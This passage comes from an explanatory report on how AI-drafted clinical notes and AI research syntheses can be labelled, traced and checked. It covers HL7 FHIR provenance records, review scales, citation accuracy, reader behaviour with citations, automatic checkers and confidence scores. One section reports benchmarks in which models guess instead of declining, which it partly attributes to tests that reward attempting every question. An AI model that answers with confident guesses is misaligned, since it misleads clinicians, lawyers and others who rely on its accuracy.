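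An element can be much larger than a passage. If a hospital stores a clinical note as one file, it can label only the entire note. If it stores the note in sections, it can label the medication section, but normally not one sentence within it.

AIAST shows only that AI took part. HL7 states that the code doesn't indicate whether a clinician reviewed the output.

The label also depends on software recording AI use accurately. HL7 leaves it to the system that produces the data to declare AI involvement, and the guide doesn't cover how to detect undeclared use.

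### The Provenance record

Information about review goes in a separate resource called Provenance. It points to the resource or element it describes and can list the AI system and its version, the time, the prompt, the patient data the system received and the people involved. In the guide's full example, the AI system is the "author" and a person is the "verifier".

A lab report doesn't contain a link to its own Provenance record, so software has to search for one. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a participant in the project, mentions a complaint from a testing event that this makes Provenance hard to use. The post suggests using the label as a cue to search.

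The bigger problem is that the label is compulsory but the Provenance record is optional. A hospital can follow the guide fully and label every AI-drafted note without recording any reviews. If a note lists no verifier, readers can't tell whether nobody checked it or the check wasn't recorded.

An earlier draft had a partial solution. It included HL7's short codes for human involvement, which software could put in the same field as AIAST:

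- AIRPT meant that an AI system had reported the content.
- CLINAST_AIRPT meant that a clinician had reviewed and asserted content that an AI system had reported.
- AIAST_CLINRPT meant that an AI system had asserted something based on what a clinician had reported.

HL7 has since removed all three. CLINAST_AIRPT would have let any reader see at a glance that someone had reviewed the text. But it could not record who did the review, when, or against what, and it could easily have stayed in place after someone changed the text. A Provenance record is a better place for this information, provided hospitals create one.

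### Where the guide stands

In the draft that HL7's members voted on in January 2026, the label was optional, partly because HL7 thought labels might have adverse effects in some uses. A label on a whole resource meant that AI had produced or altered all of it. HL7 has since made the label compulsory, removed the codes for human involvement, and added a way to record an AI system's confidence in an inference.

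In late November 2026, the working version had the status "STU 1", a standard for trial use, but it also carried a notice that it was not an authorised publication. HL7 could still change it.

There is little evidence of adoption so far. Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), a report of a developers' meeting in August, describes one live system used in two German practices with about ten doctors. The system transcribes speech, removes identifying details, extracts data with a language model and prompts the doctor to approve the result before saving it with a Provenance record. Its developer, Malte Sussdorff, said connecting it to the guide took about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation. This suggests the technical work is manageable, at least for a small product whose developer already knows FHIR.

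Participants in the meeting also pointed out that the guide doesn't explain how to connect Provenance records when several AI systems work in sequence. If one system transcribes a call, another extracts the facts and a third fills in a form, each step needs its own record. Sussdorff's system already saves the transcript separately, with its own record. Most AI scribes also work in several steps, so the problem affects ordinary clinical notes.

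### A scale for review

The guide provides a place for the verifier's name, but "verifier" could mean someone who compared every line with the transcript or someone who glanced at the first paragraph. Xexéo's review scale for academic writing, mentioned earlier, could make this clearer. It has five levels:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| E0 | Someone accepted the text without review |
| E1 | Only automated tools checked it, such as spellcheckers or AI evaluators |
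| E2 | A person reviewed selected parts or aspects |
| E3 | A person reviewed the entire passage |
| E4 | The text went through structured validation, such as review by several people, review by a domain expert or an independent check of its claims |

Suppose a doctor skims an AI scribe's note for twenty seconds and signs it. The doctor could claim E3 because they looked at the whole note, but E2 would be fairer if they paid attention only to the diagnosis and the plan. Even E4 is arguable, because a doctor is a domain expert. The scale can't settle which level applies because it covers how much of a text someone reviewed and who reviewed it, but not how carefully they read it or what they compared it with.

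Xexéo's own article has the same problem. It rates itself E3 because the author reviewed its conceptual structure and main claims, but by its definitions, reviewing selected aspects of a text is E2.

The scale works better for a summary that only another AI system has checked. This is clearly E1, so nobody can honestly present it as reviewed by a person. But E1 also covers a spellcheck, which can't detect a false claim. A higher level doesn't always mean a more reliable text, because an AI system that compares every sentence with its source may catch more false statements than a higher-ranked review by a person who reads two paragraphs out of ten. The AI system would probably still miss omissions, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes.

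Even so, a separate scale for review avoids a problem in *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, a draft standard for web pages from the AI Content Disclosure Community Group. Its value "ai-assisted" also means that a human reviewed the content, so writers can't disclose some kinds of AI help without also claiming that a review took place.

For a clinical note, a short factual statement would be more useful than a level. "Dr Okafor compared the medication paragraph with the transcript on 2 March" identifies the checker, the passage and the source it was checked against, so a later reader can judge how much to rely on the check.

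### One note from draft to copy

A statement like this can go out of date as soon as someone changes or reuses the text. In an invented case, a patient tells Dr Okafor that she has stopped taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug that can cause a cough. The medication paragraph of the AI scribe's draft correctly states, "Stopped ramipril in January because of a cough."

| What happens | What the record should show | What happens to earlier checks |
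|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 10:20. The scribe drafts a note with four paragraphs | AI draft, with the product and version. Nobody has checked it | There are none |
| 10:30. Dr Okafor compares the medication paragraph with the transcript | Dr Okafor has checked this paragraph against the transcript. Nobody has checked the other three | There are none |
| 18:00. She skims the other paragraphs and signs the note | Dr Okafor has signed this version. She checked one paragraph against the transcript and skimmed three | The 10:30 check still holds |
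| 4 March. An AI tool that shortens notes changes the sentence to "Ramipril caused a cough in January" | AI has rewritten this sentence since the signature. Nobody has checked the new wording | The check of this sentence lapses. The rest of the paragraph keeps its check |
| 9 June. Dr Lund copies the medication paragraph into a new note | Text copied from the March note, including an unchecked AI change. Dr Lund has not yet confirmed it | Dr Okafor's check covers only what the patient said in March |

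The signature at 18:00 makes Dr Okafor responsible for the whole note, but the record shouldn't mark the three skimmed paragraphs as checked. If the system stores only "signed", nobody can tell later which paragraphs were checked and which were skimmed.

The new sentence on 4 March no longer makes clear that the patient stopped the drug, so another doctor could assume she still takes it. The European Commission's test for published text depends on whether an AI change after sign-off is substantive, which software can't reliably determine. The AI tool presumably classified this change as stylistic.

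A safer rule for clinical notes is that changing a sentence's wording cancels its check, unless the person making the change confirms the new sentence against the source. Changes to fonts and spacing don't count. The rule should also apply to changes by people, since a secretary tidying the note could have made the same mistake. Rechecking takes little time if the software shows the old and new sentences side by side.

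Suppose Dr Okafor had also confirmed that nothing important was missing from the note. That check should lapse after any change, because editing one sentence could remove a fact that appeared nowhere else. The checks on the unchanged sentences would still hold. A missing fact has no element to label, so the software would have to attach a check for omissions to the whole note.

The record has to identify which version someone checked. A FHIR Provenance record can point to a particular version of a resource, but the version is optional. HL7 left it out of its own record for one of the guide's lists of codes, which GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, drafted in September 2025. The record names John Moehrke, who works on the guide, as the verifier. The project revised its codes for AI devices after the January ballot, so a reader would have to compare dates to work out what Moehrke had checked.

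### Copying a note forward

Clinicians often start a new note by copying text from an old one, which saves typing but repeats old mistakes. If Dr Lund copies the paragraph in June and the new note loses the record of who wrote and checked it, Dr Lund appears to have written it. If the note keeps the words "checked by Dr Okafor", a reader may think someone has recently confirmed the patient's medication.

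The second mistake is probably more dangerous. Dr Okafor checked that the paragraph matched what the patient said on 2 March. By June, the patient could have started or stopped several drugs, even if nobody had changed a word of the paragraph. The check is still valid for March, but the June note needs its own check, with the patient or against a current prescription list.

HL7's requirements don't mention copied text. The duty to label any AI-influenced resource arguably covers Dr Lund's note, but the system producing that note may have no record of where the pasted words came from. Copying within one record system is easier to handle, because the software can keep the AIAST label, add a link to the March note and set the review status back to "not checked". If someone copies the June note in September, the link should still lead back to the March note.

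Nargesi and colleagues (2026) warn that using language models in clinical work could mix AI-written and human-written content in patients' records, and they review technical and policy measures to keep the AI content traceable. Copying makes the two hard to separate. After text has been copied several times, a paragraph can contain sentences typed by one doctor, an AI scribe's summary and another AI tool's rewrite, and be signed by a doctor who wrote none of it.

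### Which drafts and logs to keep

Finding out how the word "stopped" was lost requires the wording from before 4 March. If the system keeps only the latest text, Dr Okafor can't show that her version was right, and the patient can't show when the mistake appeared.

In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah quoted in Healthcare IT News*, lawyer Alaap Shah recommends dividing AI material into three categories. Content that a clinician has reviewed belongs in the medical record, drafts and advisory output follow a retention policy, and system logs and confidence scores go in separate technical files. Flynn, also a lawyer, would ask whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision, and warns that keeping too much creates its own litigation risks.

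Separating the categories makes sense because a doctor looking for an allergy shouldn't have to scroll past prompts and scores. But Flynn and Shah advise healthcare organisations, and a record that is risky for a hospital in court may be useful evidence for a patient. An unedited draft with a wrong dose could show that nobody corrected the error before signing. Shah's categories also assume that it is clear what a clinician has reviewed. Dr Okafor's note is a signed document, but she only skimmed three of its four paragraphs.

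A reasonable compromise would be to keep the signed version and every later change in the medical record. The original draft, the product version and the log of edits could go in a separate store for a fixed period, with a link from the Provenance record. If the hospital deletes the recording and transcript, as NHS England allows, the record can still show that Dr Okafor compared a paragraph with the transcript, but nobody can repeat the comparison.

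### The cost of detailed records

All this detail could take staff a lot of time to record. Xexéo warns that more categories can lead to fatigue, inconsistency and false precision. The article is again an example, because it contains two different ratings of how well a reader could reconstruct its own production. An older draft of HL7's guide described full process records as very verbose and perhaps not justified once an organisation had finished trying out a model. Readers may well skip the details too, as some participants in Prajod's experiment predicted for long disclosures.

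Much of the detail in Provenance records is for searching, and nobody needs to read it during a consultation. Suppose a hospital has 40,000 notes with the AIAST label and learns that one version of its scribe, which only a few clinics used, sometimes confused doses. If the Provenance records include the version, staff can find the 2,000 notes it produced in one search. With only the label, they would have to start from all 40,000. According to Health Samurai, finding data affected by a faulty model or prompt is one of the guide's main purposes.

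The system can also hide the details until someone wants them. Sussdorff is building a small "AI assisted" marker that appears beside each field AI contributed to and opens the full Provenance record when a doctor clicks it.

Software can automatically log most of the information, including the product, the version, the time and every edit. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, argue that structured reporting can fail when it requires too much manual entry, and that the data should come from what radiologists already do, such as dictating, measuring and editing. They work for a company in the field and present a design without results from clinics, but the principle fits AI drafts well.

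Some of this information may become harder to get in the US. From January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its known risks and how well it performed. The federal government dropped this requirement in October 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Those facts described the tool rather than any particular text, but under the HL7 guide, a Provenance record is expected to link to this kind of information. Hospitals that want these facts may now have to ask for them in their contracts.

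Recording what a clinician compared the text with is harder to automate. Software can record that Dr Okafor had the transcript open, but not that she read it. A doctor who signs 25 four-paragraph notes a day, and takes two seconds to mark each paragraph as checked, spends just over three minutes a day clicking. Checking the paragraphs takes far longer, so a busy doctor will be tempted to click without checking. A button that marks all four paragraphs at once would make this even easier. Doctors should be able to sign notes with paragraphs still marked "not checked", so that they don't have to claim a review they haven't done.

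## Do citations make an AI synthesis easier to verify?

To check a sentence in an AI synthesis, a reader first has to find the source passage it came from. In a long patient record or a database of court decisions, this can take longer than reading the passage. A citation removes the search, so it should make checking quicker for busy reviewers who would otherwise skip the check. The citation only helps if the reviewer opens the cited passage and the passage supports the sentence.

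### How a statement gets its citation

Citation grounding, the linking of statements to their sources, often starts with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents before the language model writes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe this as letting the model work with an open book instead of from memory. The full process has four steps:

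1. The software searches a collection for documents that resemble the question, by their keywords or their meaning.
2. The model receives the question together with the retrieved text and writes an answer.
3. The model or a separate program links each statement in the answer to a passage.
4. A person or another program reads the passage and decides whether it supports the statement.

A tool can leave out the last step, and its answer will look exactly the same.

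Errors can also arise earlier, during retrieval, which mostly relies on similar text, whereas whether a court decision applies also depends on which court made it and when. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real decision that another judge had written in a case brought by William Luther. Checking only that the case existed would not have revealed the error.

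### Citation precision and citation recall

Two measures describe how well citations support a text. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations. The invented paragraph below, written for a ministry adviser, has one unsupported sentence and one wrong citation.

| Sentence | Citation | Does the source support it? |
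|---|---|---|
| Exam results rose after schools banned phones. | Study A | Yes |
| Weaker pupils gained the most. | Study A | Yes |
| A second study found no change in results. | Study B | Yes |
| Most teachers favour a ban. | None | No source given |
| Bans also reduced bullying. | Study C | No, Study C measured only sleep |

Three of the four citations are right, so precision is 75%. Three of the five sentences have support, so recall is 60%. Adding a correct second citation to the sentence about bullying would raise both figures to 80%, even with the wrong citation still in place.

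Testers need both numbers because a tool could reach 100% precision by citing a source for only its safest sentence. But neither number measures whether the paragraph is true. If Study A was badly designed, the two sentences that rely on it still count as fully supported.

In research, "recall" also means the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. A summary can have perfect citation recall and still miss most of the relevant studies.

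### How citations go wrong

A citation may name a source that doesn't exist. Models invent sources most often when they write from memory. *SemanticCite* (2025), a paper on an automatic citation checker, cites research in which GPT-5 made up 39% of its citations when it had no internet access. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

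A citation may also lead to a real source that does not support the claim, either because the source says something else or because the text leaves out one of its qualifications. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer "misgrounded". LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which they say could be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents.

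The hardest errors to spot are claims that the cited source supports but a later source has overruled or contradicted. In one example, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different, real case that described the old test. A lawyer who opened it would have found a passage that matched the answer, along with a LexisNexis symbol showing that the case was still good law. Only the 2022 decision would have revealed the mistake, and the answer didn't cite it. The same can happen in medicine if a summary accurately cites a small trial that a larger one has since contradicted.

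Citations help less as the problem gets subtler. A quick search exposes an invented case, but the reader has to read and understand the cited passage to find an unsupported claim, and search beyond the cited sources to learn that a case has been overruled.

### Tests of research tools

Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools in spring 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained anything false or claimed support from a source that didn't provide it. Hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest. Lexis+ AI gave an accurate and properly supported answer to 65% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool to 42%. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, by declining to answer or by not citing sources for its key claims.

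These rates are for whole answers, not individual citations. One bad citation among ten would be enough to count an answer as a hallucination. The questions were also harder than typical research questions. About a third concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, and another 22 contained a false assumption.

According to LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, the study also predates Lexis' Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, which came out in 2025. Its figures of 17% and 33% therefore can't be taken as the error rates of tools on sale today.

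A newer test had better results for AI legal research, but it didn't cover those products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products finished within four points of each other and beat the lawyers on accuracy. The market leaders are missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but then didn't want its results published. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to make the industry's products look better than they are.

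The accuracy score, which made up half of the total, measures whether the answer is right. A tool can score well on it and still cite the wrong case for a correct answer. A lawyer who puts that case in a court filing has a problem even if the tool described the law correctly.

Such tests do not easily show whether citations are getting better. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, found that evaluations appear slowly, measure different tasks and cover particular tools at a single point in time. Some newer benchmarks, including *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers long Chinese legal research reports, test the citations themselves.

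Citation accuracy matters even more for "deep research" tools, which search many sources and write long reports. If a report has 200 citations and a precision of 95%, ten are wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. The people interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) had found made-up publications, wrong citations and inaccurate summaries in AI output. They said AI shifted their effort from finding studies to checking its output. Without links to specific passages, some struggled to tell whether a summary was accurate.

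### Links from a summary to the patient's record

A reader who follows a link to a forty-page document still has to search it for the relevant passage. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a design that avoids this search. When a clinician clicks on a sentence in the summary, the original note opens beside it, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

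Forty-six medical students, residents and senior doctors tried it in half-hour video sessions between November 2023 and January 2024. They gave it an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. Several said that older systems had made them scroll through a whole note to find the source of a statement. They liked being able to check the statements that mattered to them without losing their place.

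The study shows that clinicians find such links easy to use, but Parambath and colleagues didn't measure errors caught or time spent, so we don't know whether the links help clinicians catch more errors. The two patient records were also synthetic, and the participants volunteered after an email invitation. Clinicians said they would check statements that were important or unexpected, which seems sensible, but they would have no reason to click on a wrong dose that looks normal.

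Another weakness is how the software makes the links. After the summary is complete, a program compares each of its sentences with every sentence in the original note and links it to the most similar one. If the similarity score is at least 0.70, the program labels the summary sentence "verified". But similar sentences can have opposite meanings, so the program could easily give that label to the scribe note that lost the word "null" before "demyelination". "Matched to a sentence in the note" would be a more accurate label.

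In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a pilot study of summaries for patients with heart failure, physicians who relied on the summaries tended to review records more efficiently without losing accuracy. The citation links were only one part of a well-organised summary, so they may not explain the gain in efficiency.

### Do readers open the citations?

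Citations mostly don't make an AI synthesis easier to verify. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed the browsing of 900 Americans for a month. When Google showed an AI-written summary, people clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits. Many were presumably looking up something trivial, so their behavior is a poor guide to how a lawyer reads a memo.

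People in experiments look at references more often, but still not much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users engaged with references more than users of any other system, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Participants checked a citation in fewer than 10% of the 1,976 answers that included citations. The researchers counted hovering over the citation number as checking, although this only displayed a web address.

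Participants trusted answers more when they came with relevant citations, whether or not they checked the citations. One citation raised trust about as much as five. Citations taken at random from other people's questions also raised trust, but less than relevant ones. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, an experiment with 4,927 American adults, Li and Aral (2025) also found that reference links increased trust in AI search results by about the same amount whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. People shown links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so the links prompted some of them to look. The increase in trust was clear for only three of the nine topics. It was smaller among people with a college degree, which is some reason to hope that links reassure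 professionals less.

Unlike these participants, professionals also have a duty to check, but they may not do it. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A study that logged which citations lawyers and doctors open in their normal work would be more useful than another survey of how much they trust citations.

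### Do people who open them find more errors?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI answer, which was sometimes wrong. Some answers had three links to real, relevant web pages. Most participants (189) never opened a link. When people opened one, they got the question right 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they had links and ignored them, but they took about twice as long.

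People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. Randomly varying whether an answer had links gives stronger evidence. When the AI gave no explanation, links reduced the share of wrong answers people agreed with from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised the share of right answers they agreed with from 67.2% to 73.4%. When the AI explained its wrong answers, links reduced agreement with them less, from 82.8% to 76.9%.

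Good citations help people find errors, but most errors still get through. The links in this case generally led to accurate information, and the result depends on that. Experiments by Ding and by Li and Aral suggest that random or invented links can reassure readers but not help them find errors.

What people see when they click also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about conservation. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third read another AI system's explanation of the answer. The analysis left out articles where people hadn't opened the material they were given, so it shows how well each kind works when people use it.

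| What people could open | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 41% | about 2% |

The last two columns are estimates from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups (81% to 86%), but they differed greatly in what they got wrong. People who read the AI explanation accepted nearly everything and missed more than half of the errors.

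The explanations were at an unfair disadvantage because the researchers had told the AI system to justify each answer. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might do better. But many products offer to explain their own answers, and a reader could easily mistake such an explanation for a check.

People given the paragraphs took over a quarter less time than people given the full article, and missed no more errors. The paragraphs may work less well for a real synthesis. People with the full article judged lists and summaries most accurately, although their lead over people with paragraphs could be due to chance. The participants were also members of the public reading popular science. A clinician reading a patient's record would know more and have more at stake, but would have less time.

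### Why citations can't reveal an omission

Citations support only the statements a synthesis makes, so they don't show whether it left something out. The rent memo described earlier would score 100% for both citation precision and citation recall, even though it leaves out the decision that went the other way.

A link to a short passage can also hide relevant context in the source. The highlighted sentence may report that exam results rose after a phone ban, while the next paragraph explains that the gain disappeared within a year. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working from extracted passages were faster than those with the full text but missed more key information.

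Slanted summaries are another problem that citations don't solve. One person interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* worried that AI might consistently present animal studies as more relevant to humans than they are. Even if every cited study were real and every finding accurate, it would take an expert in the field to notice the slant. Another participant never relied on a single AI tool, in case it missed relevant studies.

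Omissions are easier to find if the reader knows what a complete answer looks like. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that LexisNexis promotes AI surveys of the law in all fifty US states as a way to do weeks of research in minutes with less risk of missing something. Any reader can see if Ohio is missing from the survey, but if Ohio has two relevant statutes and the survey cites only one, the reader would have to search Ohio's laws again to find the omission.

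Tools could help by listing the sources they found but didn't use. The adviser with the phone-ban summary, which relies on eight of 40 studies, could then look through the titles of the other 32 and ask why a large trial was left out. The list wouldn't include studies the search never found, so someone would still have to run a separate search.

### What automatic checkers can do

Checking every statement by hand is slow. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays with the patients' records. Three clinicians judged each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that speed, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with thirty statements.

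VeriFact automates this comparison. It splits a summary into simple statements, searches the patient's record for relevant facts, and uses a language model to classify each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. In one example, it found support for 27 of 30 statements. According to the summary, the patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the nurses' notes showed that the tube was for a procedure. A doctor could easily miss this error because the patient did have septic shock.

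VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final labels on up to 92.7% of statements, while the clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that the system is better than the average clinician at this task. But the comparison favours the system, because the final labels come from a majority vote and further review, which remove many individual mistakes. A typical clinician would probably also agree with those labels more often than with a single colleague.

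The clinicians agreed much less about errors. When at least one of them judged a statement from an AI-written summary to be unsupported, agreement fell to between 31% and 34%, about what two-to-one splits would produce. Overall agreement was higher because most statements had clear support. A hospital considering such a checker should ask how many of the unsupported statements it catches, since overall agreement is a poor measure of that.

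VeriFact also treats the record as true. If a nurse wrote down the wrong allergy, the system will mark a summary that repeats the error as supported. In the study, the same language model wrote and judged the summaries, so it could have misread a note the same way both times.

Software can do very well at finding citations to the wrong source. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a set of AI agents that write and check research papers, tested a citation checker by changing some citations to point to the wrong paper. The checker found every one in all three runs and raised no false alarms on the unchanged citations. A second checker caught every claim that had been deliberately stretched beyond its evidence, with two false alarms. Planted errors may be easier to find than those that models make on their own, but software still seems well suited to checking whether a cited paper supports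 the claim attached to it.

None of these tests checked for missing facts. VeriFact could find support for every statement in a summary that left out half of the important facts. In Chung's study, the AI-written summaries had a median length of 164 words, compared with 334 for those written by doctors.

A checker for omissions has to start from the source, as the two fact-listing methods from Fox and colleagues do. The more cautious method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. It identifies the missing fact in each note it flags, so a clinician can quickly decide whether the fact matters. Simply telling an ordinary AI judge to also look for missing information worked badly. With yes-or-no answers, these judges flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

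A note that passes the cautious method is only slightly less likely to have an omission than an unchecked note. Suppose 20 of a clinic's 100 notes have an omission. The method would flag about five of them, plus two clean notes. Of the 93 notes that passed, about 15 would still have an omission, so the chance of an omission would fall from 20% before the check to about 16% after it. The more sensitive method would only reduce it to about 14%.

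### What "machine-checked" may claim

Many readers would assume that a text marked only "machine-checked" is accurate and complete. Current evidence supports a much narrower claim, that software compared the statements in a particular version with particular sources and got a certain result. For the hospital summary above, an accurate mark might read, "Software compared 30 statements with the patient's notes and found support for 27. It did not check for missing information."

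The mark should link to the three statements without support, and the record behind it should include the checker's name and version. A legal memo also needs a line on whether anyone confirmed that the cited cases are still good law, because comparing a sentence with its source can't show this. If the software only confirmed that the cited cases exist, the mark should read "citations exist", since a reader would take "citations checked" to mean more.

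A doctor may then review and correct the three statements. The mark can name the doctor as the reviewer of those three, but the other 27 have still had only a machine check.

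## Can confidence marks direct readers to the weak passages?

Checking a thirty-statement hospital summary can take a clinician more than an hour, so most reviewers will check only part of it. A confidence mark, such as shading behind a doubtful phrase or a percentage beside a sentence, could help them choose which part. The marks help only if the marked passages contain more of the errors than the unmarked ones and reviewers keep reading the rest.

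### Where a confidence score comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) groups the usual methods of estimating a model's confidence by whether they use token probabilities, the model's own stated confidence or agreement among repeated answers. A separate checker is another option.

- Software can use the probability that the model gave to each word it picked. A word with a probability of 0.55 gets an uncertainty of 0.45.
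- A prompt can ask the model to state its confidence, usually as a percentage.
- Software can have the model answer the same question ten times and count how many answers support a claim.
- A separate program, often one trained on errors that people have marked, can score the finished text.

Token probabilities measure how predictable a word was, not whether it is right. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", where the year should be 1903. The word "physicist" is correct but gets a moderate uncertainty score, because many other words could have followed "Polish". A single uncertainty score for the whole sentence, 0.52, doesn't show which part is wrong, but separate scores for each claim do, with 0.08 for "Polish physicist" and 0.81 for "1901".

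Generating repeated answers is slow and expensive, and comparing them can't expose a mistake the model makes every time. If an AI scribe's speech recognition drops "null" before "demyelination", ten drafts from the same transcript will all contain the wrong finding.

### Calibration

A tool is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its statements that prove correct. Suppose a tool marks 80 statements in a memo as 95% certain and 20 as 70% certain. If 76 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 are right, the tool is perfectly calibrated. If only 68 of the 80 are right, the tool is overconfident, and those statements contain 12 errors instead of the 4 that 95% confidence implies.

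A tool's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. If it marks each of 100 statements as 90% certain and exactly 90 are right, the scores don't show which ten are wrong. To direct a reader to the errors, the scores also have to be lower for wrong statements than for right ones.

Zhang and colleagues built a small program that uses a model's internal calculations to give each claim in an answer an uncertainty score. They trained it to predict how often repeated answers would fail to support the claim, which is 10 to 20 times faster than generating those answers. Across five open models, it gave the less certain of two claims the higher score 91% to 94% of the time. Its scores were off by 0.11 to 0.13 on average, so a claim that should have scored 0.30 might get 0.18 or 0.42. The scores are accurate enough for deciding which passages to check first, but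 too rough to print as exact percentages.

The target in these tests was the model's consistency, so an error the model confidently repeated would count as a safe claim. The answers also typically contained about 15 claims, far fewer than a long legal memo.

A single confidence score for a whole text becomes less informative as the text gets longer. If each claim is 97% likely to be right and errors are independent, an answer with 15 claims has a 63% chance of containing no errors, and a memo with 100 claims has about a 5% chance. Nearly every long text would therefore get a low score, and an average per claim would not show which passage is weak.

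### Confidence in a sentence and strength of evidence

Medical reviewers often use GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of the evidence about an outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating for reasons such as badly run trials, conflicting results or small numbers of patients.

Suppose an AI synthesis contains the sentence "Patients taking the supplement had two fewer migraines a month", based on one small and badly run trial. The software may justifiably report 98% confidence that the sentence matches the trial report, but a reviewer using GRADE would probably rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. A doctor who sees "98%" beside the sentence could easily conclude that the supplement almost certainly works.

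Confidence marks can also make a well-supported statement look weak. A statement that rests on several large trials might get a low score because the drug has two common names and the model could have used either. A doctor might then doubt the treatment for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

The two ratings need separate wording, such as "Matches the trial report: very likely" and "Certainty that the supplement works: very low". Neither rating shows whether a person has checked the sentence.

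### How often models guess

A model could show readers the limits of its knowledge by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess instead. It covers factual recall in fields including law and health. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that weren't fully correct, including partly right answers and refusals.

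*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in October.

A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, because the correct answers aren't in the calculation. Here is roughly what the October figures mean for 100 questions:

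| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

The numbers for Opus follow from its net score of 48 (right answers minus wrong ones). Excluding partly right answers, about 20% of Opus's answers were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Opus gave seven more right answers than Carbon, but also about a dozen more wrong ones. For a legal memo that someone will file, many lawyers would prefer Carbon, even though it leaves more questions unanswered.

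Artificial Analysis (2025) blames the guessing partly on tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones, which encourages companies to build models that attempt every question. The rates can fall quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions.

These rates don't predict the errors of an AI scribe, which works from a transcript, or of a legal tool that retrieves cases. They may still matter when the source has a gap, because a model that tends to guess may be more likely to fill the gap than to leave it blank. One scribe, for example, turned unintelligible words into an aspirin allergy.

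### What readers do with the marks

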